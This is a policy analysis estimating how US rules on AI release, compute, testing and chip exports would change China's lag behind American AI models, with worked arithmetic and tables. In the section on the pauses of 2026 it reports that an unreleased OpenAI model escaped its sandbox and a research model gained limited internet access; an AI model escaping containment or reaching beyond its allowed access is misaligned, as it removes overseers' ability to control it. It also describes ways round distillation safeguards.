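A 99% cut in data should reduce what Chinese developers learn by less than 99%. One per cent of 180 million messages is 1.8 million, or 18 to 45 billion tokens at Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per message. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil R1 at only about 4 billion tokens. Developers would probably learn less from the remaining data than before because the reasoning is missing, and copying one model's mathematical reasoning takes less data than copying a frontier model's whole range of skills. Still, they probably learn far more from the first few billion tokens than from the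 last hundred billion.

Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. The answer to a mathematics problem can be a single number, and competitors can learn little from it without the steps that led to it. In programming, customers need to see the code and the actions a model takes on their computers, so these can't be hidden. ChinaTalk thinks coding is where Chinese developers have learned most from American models and come closest to matching them, so hiding reasoning may do least to protect the skill that most needs protection.

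There are early signs that the defences against distillation are having an effect. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported in late November that DeepSeek was struggling with the new restrictions. The report forecast that the gap with American models, then three to six months, could grow to about nine. If the defences were the only cause, that would put the value of distillation at three to six months. But Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad at about the same time, and Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to those chips, so a wider gap this winter would not show which restriction had caused it.

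### What a slowdown would take away

*America First*, by mtslive, proposes measuring what share of each new foreign model comes from the public abilities of American models. Nobody yet publishes this measure, which would help show whether slowing American models alone would slow Chinese ones.

IFP's estimate measures how far Chinese developers trail American ones, not how fast they advance. It implies that Chinese developers relying on their own chips would reach each level of capability about 13 months after American developers, up from 6.5 months now. If their compute kept growing as fast as American compute, losing distillation would set them back once, by 6.5 months, but they would still advance at the same speed.

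Suppose American progress fell to half its present speed and Chinese developers could continue at today's pace. If they kept the full benefit of distillation, they would close a 6.5-month gap in 13 months. If they lost the benefit at once, they would start 13 months behind and need 26 months to catch up. On these assumptions, China would still catch up, but its dependence on American models would double the time it needs. The slowdown would bring China down to the same speed as the United States, as the water-skier comparison implies, only if Chinese developers also ran short of new ideas. Whether they would depends on the parts of drafting that IFP left out.

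The loss would also take time to have an effect. American companies would not withdraw the models they had already released, and Chinese developers have not finished learning from them, so the first months of a slowdown might set China back very little. The setback would grow as Chinese developers had less left to learn from the existing models, but so would their incentive to hire experts and build original environments. The effect of a slowdown depends on how much one more month of American progress adds to Chinese progress, which can differ greatly from an average over several years.

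The average itself has changed a good deal. At its widest since 2023, the gap was 14 months on Epoch AI's measure, which is longer than IFP expects from today's difference in compute alone and shows no sign of any benefit from distillation. But the compute ratio was different then, and so was what Chinese developers could learn from American models. Lambert thinks Claude is much more useful now for training other models to do agentic work than earlier versions were, and that this advantage will fade within months as other models catch up. Chinese developers would have a lot to copy if a slowdown began just after a major American advance, but if it began just before one, they would have to make the advance themselves or wait.

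## What each kind of US rule would do to the gap

American rules can affect Chinese developers by slowing research in American labs, which eventually leaves less to follow, or by delaying their access to the results. Most rules do much more of one than the other. A mandatory wait before release delays access to new models but doesn't slow American research. If the rule is a cap on compute, research slows, but Chinese developers can still copy each finished model.

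Most of the AI bills now before Congress concern the release of models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in early December: a draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

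A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis compares limits on what developers may use to build models with longer waits before release. It concludes that limits on inputs would take away a good part of the US lead but probably not all of it, while release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. The analysis assumes that China trails by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 without drafting. It uses scenarios that might both become law and work, but acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like.

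Illustrative arithmetic shows how differently the rules would affect the gap. It starts from a public gap of 6.5 months and an internal gap of 8.5 months, which adds ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models.

### Disclosure and testing

Disclosure duties burden developers so little that their direct effect on the gap is only days. Astral Codex Ten calculated three to six days, even with dangerous-capability tests and outside audits included.

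The content of the disclosures could matter more than the cost of writing them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists model cards, the reports companies publish about new models, among the ways AI companies learn one another's methods. Fist and colleagues want American laboratories to publish much more, including how capability grows with the resources spent on reinforcement learning and how best to divide compute between the stages of training. They expect this to give China little, because the leading companies in both countries probably know most of it already. They make an exception for new breakthroughs and would limit legal duties to risk management.

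Their argument is convincing for well-known results. It is harder to judge for recent ones, because a developer with few chips gains a lot from knowing which experiments to skip, and outsiders can't easily check what Chinese laboratories already know. One item on their list, how much better each company's internal models are than its public ones, would help measure the gap.

Testing affects the gap only if developers have to wait for the result. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. But the developer would generally have to carry out any agency recommendations before release, and that could take longer than the review.

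If a 30-day wait did not slow Chinese developers, it would reduce the public gap from 6.5 months to 5.5 and leave the internal gap unchanged. The real effect would probably be smaller, because part of the review could overlap with the testing developers already do before release.

### Release delays

A longer wait before release gives Chinese developers time to catch up with the public models, but also less to learn from. In ChinaTalk's example, learning from American models saves Chinese laboratories about six months, and American laboratories hold their models for an extra six. Chinese laboratories then lose roughly six months of fresh models, so the balance may hardly change.

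How far that holds depends on how much progress China loses. The table shows the result of a six-month delay after both countries have adjusted.

| Progress China loses | Public gap | Internal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
| None | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 months | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| 6 months | 6.5 | 14.5 |

If drafting is worth 6.5 months and the delay removes five of them, the public gap barely changes while the internal gap grows by five months. But a release delay would not stop all drafting, because Chinese developers could still buy cheaper data, read papers, steal secrets and learn from older American models. If drafting is worth only three months in total, the low end of the plausible range, the delay would cut the public gap to 3.5 months or less.

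A release delay would also shrink the public gap before it recovered. In the earlier model, where Chinese speed equals *h* + *k* × gap, with *h* at 0.3, *k* at 0.1 and a starting gap of seven months, six months without any new American release would reduce the public gap to about 2.5 months. Once releases resumed at the old pace, the gap would climb back to about 5.6 months within a year. The delay could therefore look like a failure during its first six months, even if it later preserved the lead.

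A complete wait should also limit distillation better than the filters American companies now use, because two ways around current protections work only on models with outside users. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some of them sell their users' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, which makes hiding a model's reasoning less effective as protection.

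Exceptions would weaken that protection. Developers want trusted partners to have early access, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, and any of those partners could be the source of a leak. Chinese developers can distil from one another, as CNAS notes, so a leak to one could benefit the others.

An order to shut down a model already on sale would have much the same effect. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, so it would leave out an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. An order could shrink the public gap while the developer kept working on its next model.

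Release delays protect the American lead because they don't slow American research, but for the same reason they do little about accidents inside the laboratories. Fist and colleagues also warn that a growing difference between internal and public models could concentrate economic power in one company, or give it a significant advantage in fields such as hacking and persuasion.

### A one-off cut in compute

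The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, or 3.25 months for each of its four doublings. If a rule halved American compute, the advantage would fall to eightfold and the gap would shrink from 6.5 months to 3.25. A 10% cut would shrink the gap by about two weeks, and a cut of three quarters would close it. This is why ChinaTalk thinks American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than one might expect.

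The result depends heavily on how many months of lead each doubling of compute adds. IFP's August figures imply about 4.5 months, in which case halving American compute would leave a gap of only two months. But the real loss might be smaller, because the calculation ignores that Chinese developers would have less to copy as the gap narrowed.

A one-off cut to American compute would shrink the lead only once, as long as compute then grew at its former rate. American developers would reach each level of capability later than they would have without the cut, but they would advance as fast as before.

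A law's effect also depends on which compute it counts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at about $5 billion, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

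A cap on final runs would leave about nine tenths of OpenAI's research spending untouched, and the company could use that money to try to get more out of smaller runs. But the cap would also limit the size of the largest model, so its effect could be larger than final runs' roughly 10% share of spending suggests.

A cap on pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, would cover even less. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training used 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will use a projected 7% in late 2026.

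A rule that reduced American experiments would also leave Chinese developers with fewer results to copy. Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers save on experiments by learning from the leader, which should make final training runs a larger share of the followers' spending. MiniMax's spending fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

The calculation compares whole industries, but each frontier model is built by one company. In an older forecast, the AI Futures Project expected the leading American company to have 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by 2027, and a single Chinese national project to have 10%. Halving the American company's share would leave it with 7.5% to 10%, no more than the Chinese project. That forecast assumed that Beijing would begin pooling its chips in 2026. As long as Chinese laboratories each have to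 find their own chips, a cut would leave American companies much further ahead than if they faced a single national project.

### Lasting limits on growth and automated research

A limit that continues to hold back American progress costs more of the lead every month. Let *L* be the lead in months of progress at today's pace, and let *r* be American speed as a fraction of today's. As before, *d* is the share of the American slowdown that passes on to China. American developers lose 1 − *r* months of progress each month and Chinese developers lose *d*(1 − *r*), so the lead shrinks by the difference and parity comes after

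*L* / ((1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)) months.

With a lead of seven months, this gives:

| American speed | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.75 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of today's | 28 months | 56 months | 112 months | Never |
| Half of today's | 14 | 28 | 56 | Never |
| Complete halt | 7 | 14 | 28 | Never |

If a rule halves the speed of US development, the US lead lasts 14 months if Chinese development doesn't slow and 28 months if it slows half as much. For the lead to last indefinitely, Chinese developers would have to slow down as much as American ones, so if a rule halted US development, they would have to stop too.

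No one has measured *d*. China's shortage of chips makes a surge during an American slowdown unlikely, as Qian argues. But Chan's testimony gives reason to think *d* is below 1, since distillation can improve a model only so much and Chinese laboratories publish real innovations. In 2022, as many as half the researchers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, were Chinese.

A fixed *d* is also unrealistic, because *d* should fall as the gap closes. Near parity, Chinese developers would have little left to copy, so their speed would depend on their own research and a further American slowdown would hardly affect them. Epoch AI similarly argues that copying mainly helps a follower catch up, and that the follower could pass the frontier only by innovating faster itself. As in the earlier model, Chinese developers would overtake only if their own research was faster than the restricted American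 pace.

The rules might not slow Chinese developers right away, because they could still learn from models already released. Suppose the rules cut American progress to half speed, while Chinese progress kept its previous speed for six months and then slowed by half as much as American progress. China would catch up after 22 months instead of 28.

The formula also assumes that Chinese developers need seven months to match seven months of American progress. scaling01's forward-looking estimate for Mythos Preview was 11 months. If American developers slowed to half speed, an 11-month lead would last 22 months, even if Chinese developers did not slow down at all. The gap would close in steps, because each laboratory releases a model only every few weeks or months.

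A cap on American compute would narrow the gap more than a one-off cut, because Chinese compute could keep growing. If Chinese compute doubled every year while American compute stood still, the United States would lose 3.25 months of its lead each year, and the 6.5-month gap would be gone in two years. A long ban on new data centres could have a similar effect, and it would be slow to undo because the missing data centres would still have to be built after Congress repealed it. IFP's plan would have almost no effect on the gap until automated research crossed a danger threshold. Companies would then keep their chips but use them for other work, so the plan would be easier to reverse than a ban.

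Limits on automated research are the hardest to evaluate because their effect has to be measured against the gap that would exist without them, not against today's gap. Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same. A limit would give up that future gain. If automated research raised the pace of Chinese AI development to 1.5 times today's, a rule that held American developers at their current pace would let China close a seven-month gap in 14 months.

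Chip shortages would hold Chinese developers back here as well. The AI Futures Project modelled a laboratory that gained the equivalent of 1,000 times as many top researchers but no extra compute. In the model, progress became only 25 times as fast because experiments still needed chips. The forecast is about systems that did not yet exist, but it suggests that automation alone would not cancel the American advantage in compute.

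Recursive self-improvement could also change how many months of lead a compute advantage provides. The figure of 3.25 months per doubling comes from years in which people did most of the research. If progress became twice as fast in both countries, a 16-fold compute advantage would provide a lead of 6.5 months instead of 13. But if extra chips also sped up the leader's research, the lead from the same advantage could grow each year. The evidence of acceleration up to August was mixed. According to Fist and colleagues, Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models starting a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration.

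### Limits on open release

A rule against publishing the parameters of American frontier models would change the gap very little, because the leading American companies already keep theirs private. Chris McGuire said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that Kimi K3 was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model. Chinese developers would lose few American models worth copying.

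The rule would matter more if an American company planned to release the weights of a frontier model. A Chinese developer with the weights could train its own model to match the released model's output probabilities, which is distillation in the original sense, and no company could stop it by blocking its account. Company policies on open releases do change. Epoch AI notes that Meta backed away from them and then said it would eventually offer open versions of its next models.

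American developers could also keep studying Chinese open-weight models under a ban that covered only American releases. But the ban would have a limited effect on misuse. McGuire cited a joint American and British government assessment that put Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in hacking ability. If Chinese developers keep that pace and keep publishing their best models, the ban would delay the spread of dangerous hacking ability by about six months.

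### The same year under different rules

The table compares the gaps a year after each of the stricter rules begins, and shows how misleading the public gap can be. It covers one case in which China loses no time and another in which China loses half a month for every month the rule sets back American progress or delays American releases.

| Rule | Public gap, China loses nothing | Public gap, China loses half | Internal gap, China loses nothing | Internal gap, China loses half |
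|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 8.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 30-day test before release | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Six-month release delay | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Compute halved once | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Progress at half speed | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

A six-month release delay and a year at half speed would look the same on public leaderboards because they lead to the same public gap, but the internal gap would be six months wider after the delay. People who care mainly about the lead should therefore prefer release delays, while people who fear what laboratories build and use internally have more reason to want a speed limit. In a second year, the speed limit would take away another six months of American progress, while the release delay would cause no further loss.

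### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

American developers interrupted training or held back models several times in 2026, which partially tests what US rules would do to the gap. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October, so the second pause lasted a month at most. OpenAI also cancelled a planned release.

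Pauses this short could hardly show up in the measurements. If all American progress had stopped for a month and China had lost nothing, the gap would have narrowed by one month, but the two general indexes that scaling01 used for Kimi K3 differed by about three months. The pauses also applied to only one company, whereas a law would bind its American rivals too. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading public model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware.

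The gap could widen to nine months after the pauses, according to the forecast in Tom's Hardware. If China kept its speed whenever Americans slowed down, the gap should have narrowed instead. But the new defences against distillation and the November rule on renting chips abroad arrived in the same autumn, and they could also explain a wider gap.

Either change could have outweighed the pauses. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the chip rule could eventually delay the compute available to Chinese developers by about six months, though the gap between models would probably change by less. Kyle Chan said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the defences against distillation would have an effect sooner, because they hinder post-training for updates to existing models. The limits on renting would mostly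 affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

Z.ai's experience fits that order. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but has delayed it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. This is some of the best recent evidence for ChinaTalk's view of release delays, since a Chinese developer apparently slowed down when it could learn less from American models. But it depends on an anonymous source. According to the same report, the safeguards have also slowed Moonshot, which denies that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

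Anthropic's handling of Mythos is closer to a test of a release delay. The public got a model of about that level on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. With the usual two months of internal use, the release would have come in late April, so the extra delay was about six weeks.

With the average lag of seven months, an equivalent Chinese model would arrive in early January 2027 if Chinese progress follows American releases, or in late November 2026 if it follows American capability, whether or not the public can use it. These dates are too close together to show which explanation is right, because the lag has ranged from four to 14 months on Epoch AI's measure. The June release date used for the January estimate is also uncertain because, according to a discussion on ChinaTalk, Washington decided that month, apparently within 24 hours, to cut off access to the strongest American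 model.

Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027, and Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Tang expected a Mythos-level model before the end of 2026. If a Chinese model caught up in January, that would fit the view that American releases set the pace, but the chip rule and the new defences against distillation could have caused the same delay.

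## What Chinese developers would lose without American chips, cloud access and research ties

Domestic rules limit what American laboratories may build or release, while export controls limit what Chinese companies may buy or rent. A government could adopt either without the other, but people often propose them together, as Amodei does. Pacing shortens the American lead, while export controls lengthen it. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing.

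A cap on American compute could help Chinese developers if Washington did nothing about exports. American companies can't get enough chips now, so they buy most of the ones Nvidia can't sell to China, as 80,000 Hours points out. A cap would weaken that demand, leaving Nvidia with more chips to sell abroad and a stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell to China. However, American companies would still need many chips to run models for their customers.

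### How one policy can lead to the other

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government responded to a safety concern by ordering the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed showed only minor software flaws that were already known. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

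The government relaxed the order in less than three weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic then said it would give federal authorities its new frontier models to test before release. The export control therefore led to something close to the pre-release testing that others want Congress to require. The order worked like a short release delay. It can't have set Chinese developers back more than a few weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

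Customer checks by cloud companies could also serve both policies. To enforce a cap on training compute, the government would need to know who was running large training jobs, including in rented data centres abroad, where an American company might go to avoid the cap. The same records would show which customers were Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* called for such checks partly because estimates of Chinese compute vary widely. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require them for export control. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the department presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use.

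A licensing law might also restrict what developers publish about dangerous methods. Chinese developers would then lose access to those methods along with everyone else, even if the law never mentioned China.

### China's dependence on American hardware

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, though TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. In June 2026 testimony, the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress that American companies' 2026 production would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei's would equal 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much. The Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei's output higher, at 4% of Nvidia's, but only by assuming that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026.

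China has trouble manufacturing advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Chinese factories therefore use older machines, and a larger share of their chips is defective. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of the chips made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. China also can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need, and American rules have banned its sale to China since December 2024.

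Huawei's software is another obstacle. Developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented, and Nvidia's equivalent had a 12-year head start. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

The next generation of chips may increase Nvidia's advantage. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) in a low-precision format, and Nvidia's Rubin at 35 petaflops for comparable dense calculations, a ratio of about 17. The Hudson Institute's testimony puts the difference per chip at five to eight times today and forecasts that it will also reach about 17 times by 2027.

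In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He added that Chinese companies already used most of their compute to serve customers. If they lost chips, they would have to turn customers away or do less research.

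Most of China's compute comes from American chips, some of which Chinese companies buy legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, mostly designed for games, because these fall just under the limits in the export rules.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates, one from chips that went missing from legal supply chains and the other from the volumes dealers handled on China's grey market. Public allegations covered chips with almost as much computing power as 300,000 Nvidia H100s. After allowing for undetected cases and false allegations, Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's compute.

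Renting chips avoids the need to move them. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home. Larger deals have followed, including Tencent's agreement to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie noted in May that such arrangements were legal and that many customers had signed contracts for five to seven years. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports IFP's estimates of how much compute China rents.

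| What the estimate measures | Estimate | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output of AI computing power compared with China's | About 50 times | 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| Chinese compute from American chips | Two thirds | End of 2027, forecast | 80,000 Hours |
| Chinese compute from smuggled chips | About a third | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese compute rented abroad | A quarter, rising to a third | End of 2026, end of 2027 | Singh, citing IFP |
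| Huawei AI chips with Chinese-made memory | 16% | 2026 | 80,000 Hours |

The shares overlap and refer to different dates, so they can't be added together. China's total computing capacity is also uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk reached 2.8 million by estimating demand.

### What the loss of chips would be worth

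IFP's earlier figure of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute gives a rough idea of the cost. If Chinese developers lost a share *s* of their compute, they would fall behind by a further

3.25 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) months.

Losing the quarter of their compute that they rent would set Chinese developers back about 1.3 months, and losing a third would set them back 1.9. If every American chip stopped working for them at the end of 2027, they would lose two thirds of their compute and fall back by about five months. Export controls can't do that, because chips already in China keep running. Developers could reduce the delay by serving customers with Chinese chips and saving their Nvidia chips for training, as ByteDance and Tencent were planning in 2025.

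Future sales matter more. The Institute for Progress calculated that if the United States exported no AI chips to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four. If each country's total stock of chips eventually reached the same ratios, compute alone would give the United States a lead of about 16 months in the first case and at most 6.5 months in the second. The difference is about three times the lead the United States would lose by halving its own compute. A government that passed strict domestic rules could therefore protect more of its lead through chip export policy than through the details of those rules.

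### The restrictions of autumn 2026

The Commerce Department's 16 November rule was the first to control remote access to chips as well as their shipment. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Tencent's Japanese contract covers 20 times as many chips, and newer ones. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre. It also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply a model for a Chinese company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

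The rule allows applications for licences, which the department will consider case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so many Chinese companies could still use their rented chips when reports of a slowdown appeared in late November.

Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and has been trying to rent more in Europe. According to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations cited by The Business Times, the company expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

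This is a much larger setback than the 1.3 months calculated for the country as a whole. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips, while Alibaba and other large companies have more of their own. Moonshot also makes the leading Chinese model, so its delay could widen the measured gap even if the rest of the industry kept advancing. But a model released after a year may be a bigger improvement than one released after six months, so doubling the time between releases doesn't necessarily halve the rate of progress.

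The claim that the gap could grow to nine months comes from one source's account of an estimate made inside DeepSeek, according to SBS News' *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a Korean report that relays The Information. The estimate assumed that American companies would block distillation completely. It didn't include any loss of chips, although Tom's Hardware presented it alongside the export controls. Distillation has not been completely blocked, since Moonshot has reportedly started to distil models from Google and Meta.

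Changes in testing made the gap appear to grow even faster. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index grew by 15 points in the autumn, but nine of those points appeared when Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index. The other six came with newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The chip rule can't explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, because Moonshot published the model's weights in early November, before Washington announced the rule.

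The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is better evidence of a slowdown, but the distillation defences are the likelier cause, because the company missed its November date before the chip rule could have had much effect. A fair test of the rule would be whether companies that rent most of their compute fall further behind after February than those that own their chips, since distillation defences should affect both groups.

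### Researchers and publications

China would lose less in the short term if research ties broke. According to Qian, people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Most stay there. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much, and the chip shortage also makes it harder for them to recruit because they can offer less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

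Rules that drove these researchers away would therefore hurt American laboratories first. The June order against Anthropic would have cut off the company's foreign employees from its strongest models. If such an order lasted, researchers who are not American citizens would have a reason to leave, and some would probably go to China. In a June discussion at Brookings, David Edelman, a former White House official, called talent a main reason to expect the United States to stay ahead in innovation and warned that the country could squander it. Kyle Chan said in the same discussion that cutting scientific exchange too radically could backfire on the United States.

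Papers and joint projects also matter, but their value is hard to measure in months. The earlier estimates by ChinaTalk and IFP imply that, apart from distillation, Chinese developers gain at most a month from trailing, and published research accounts for only part of that. This figure is plausible for the next year or two, because American companies already keep many of their best methods private, but it is probably too low for a longer period. Google's paper on the transformer gave Chinese developers the basis for nearly all their language models since, and a limit on publication could deny them the next idea of that kind. American researchers would also lose if joint work ended, since Chinese laboratories publish much of what they learn about training efficient models.

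### Whether denial speeds up self-reliance

Export controls may eventually leave China less dependent on American technology. Chan thinks they slow Chinese training now, but over the medium to long term encourage China to rebuild almost the whole chip supply chain at home. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued in April that export controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI.

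Beijing has been reluctant to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which shows how little it wants to rely on American supply. It has reportedly urged companies to use Chinese alternatives. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's account of the Chinese debate, describes a fear that the H200 would make the country's AI depend on a supply that Washington could cut off at any time.

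This supports the claim that past controls strengthened the case for self-reliance. But China's policy of self-reliance is older than the controls on AI chips, which began in 2022. A plan from 2017 already identified hardware as a weakness, and the government has invested heavily in chips since then. Edelman asks whether Xi Jinping would have found enough support at home for such an expensive effort without American pressure, and concedes that we may never know.

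Chinese chips have improved. Tom's Hardware reported in spring 2026 that they were becoming competitive for running models, though not yet for training them, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the first training runs on them. The new rule seems to have added some urgency. On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive told investors that domestic chips would support all of the company's training, and a day later the head of MiniMax told staff that MiniMax would move faster to chips from Huawei and Alibaba.

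SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for Huawei to meet a large part of Chinese demand. But that estimate covers the processors, and an AI chip also needs fast memory, which China can't yet make in sufficient quantity. Epoch AI expects Chinese producers won't close the gap this decade, even if Huawei keeps to its plans and the memory makers reach their targets. Huawei hopes to catch up mainly by stacking circuits, but the first AI chip to use its method is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first chip with stacked circuits.

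Developers can respond to a chip shortage more quickly by designing models that need fewer chips. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the shortage may have led to a useful improvement within months. However, American companies could copy the design and run it on far more chips.

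Chinese developers would therefore feel the losses well before most of the gains. A new American model can become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June. Losing rented chips should affect the flagship models due in 2027. A ban on chip sales would take longer to matter, as developers' existing chips fell further behind new American ones. Domestic production would make up for little of this before 2030. Export controls could therefore slow Chinese developers throughout if strict American rules lasted only a year or two, but the Chinese industry might no longer need American chips if the rules were still in force in the 2030s.

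## Whether US rules would shrink or enlarge the market for Chinese models

US rules could also change how much Chinese developers sell, and the change could go in either direction.

If Congress required a test or a licence for every frontier model offered in the United States, including foreign ones, Chinese developers would have to comply or give up their American customers. If the rules bound only American companies, and delayed their models or raised their prices, some customers might switch to Chinese models. The voluntary federal framework, with its reported exception for open-source models, is closer to the second case.

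A US rule that treated all developers alike could shrink the market for Chinese models in the United States and enlarge it abroad. The rule would apply to Chinese models only inside the United States, but if it delayed an American company's new model, customers everywhere would normally have to wait.

### What Chinese developers earn and where

MiniMax and Z.ai both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their accounts are public. MiniMax depends heavily on foreign customers. About 73% of its 2025 revenue came from outside mainland China, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts the share for the first half of 2026 at 60.8%, or $70.8 million of $116.6 million. Foreign sales more than tripled in a year, but sales in mainland China grew even faster.

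MiniMax's accounts report revenue from the rest of the world as a single figure, so they don't show how much the company would lose by leaving the American market. The loss would also depend on which products a law covered. More than a third of MiniMax's revenue comes from consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo AI, and a law on frontier models might not apply to those.

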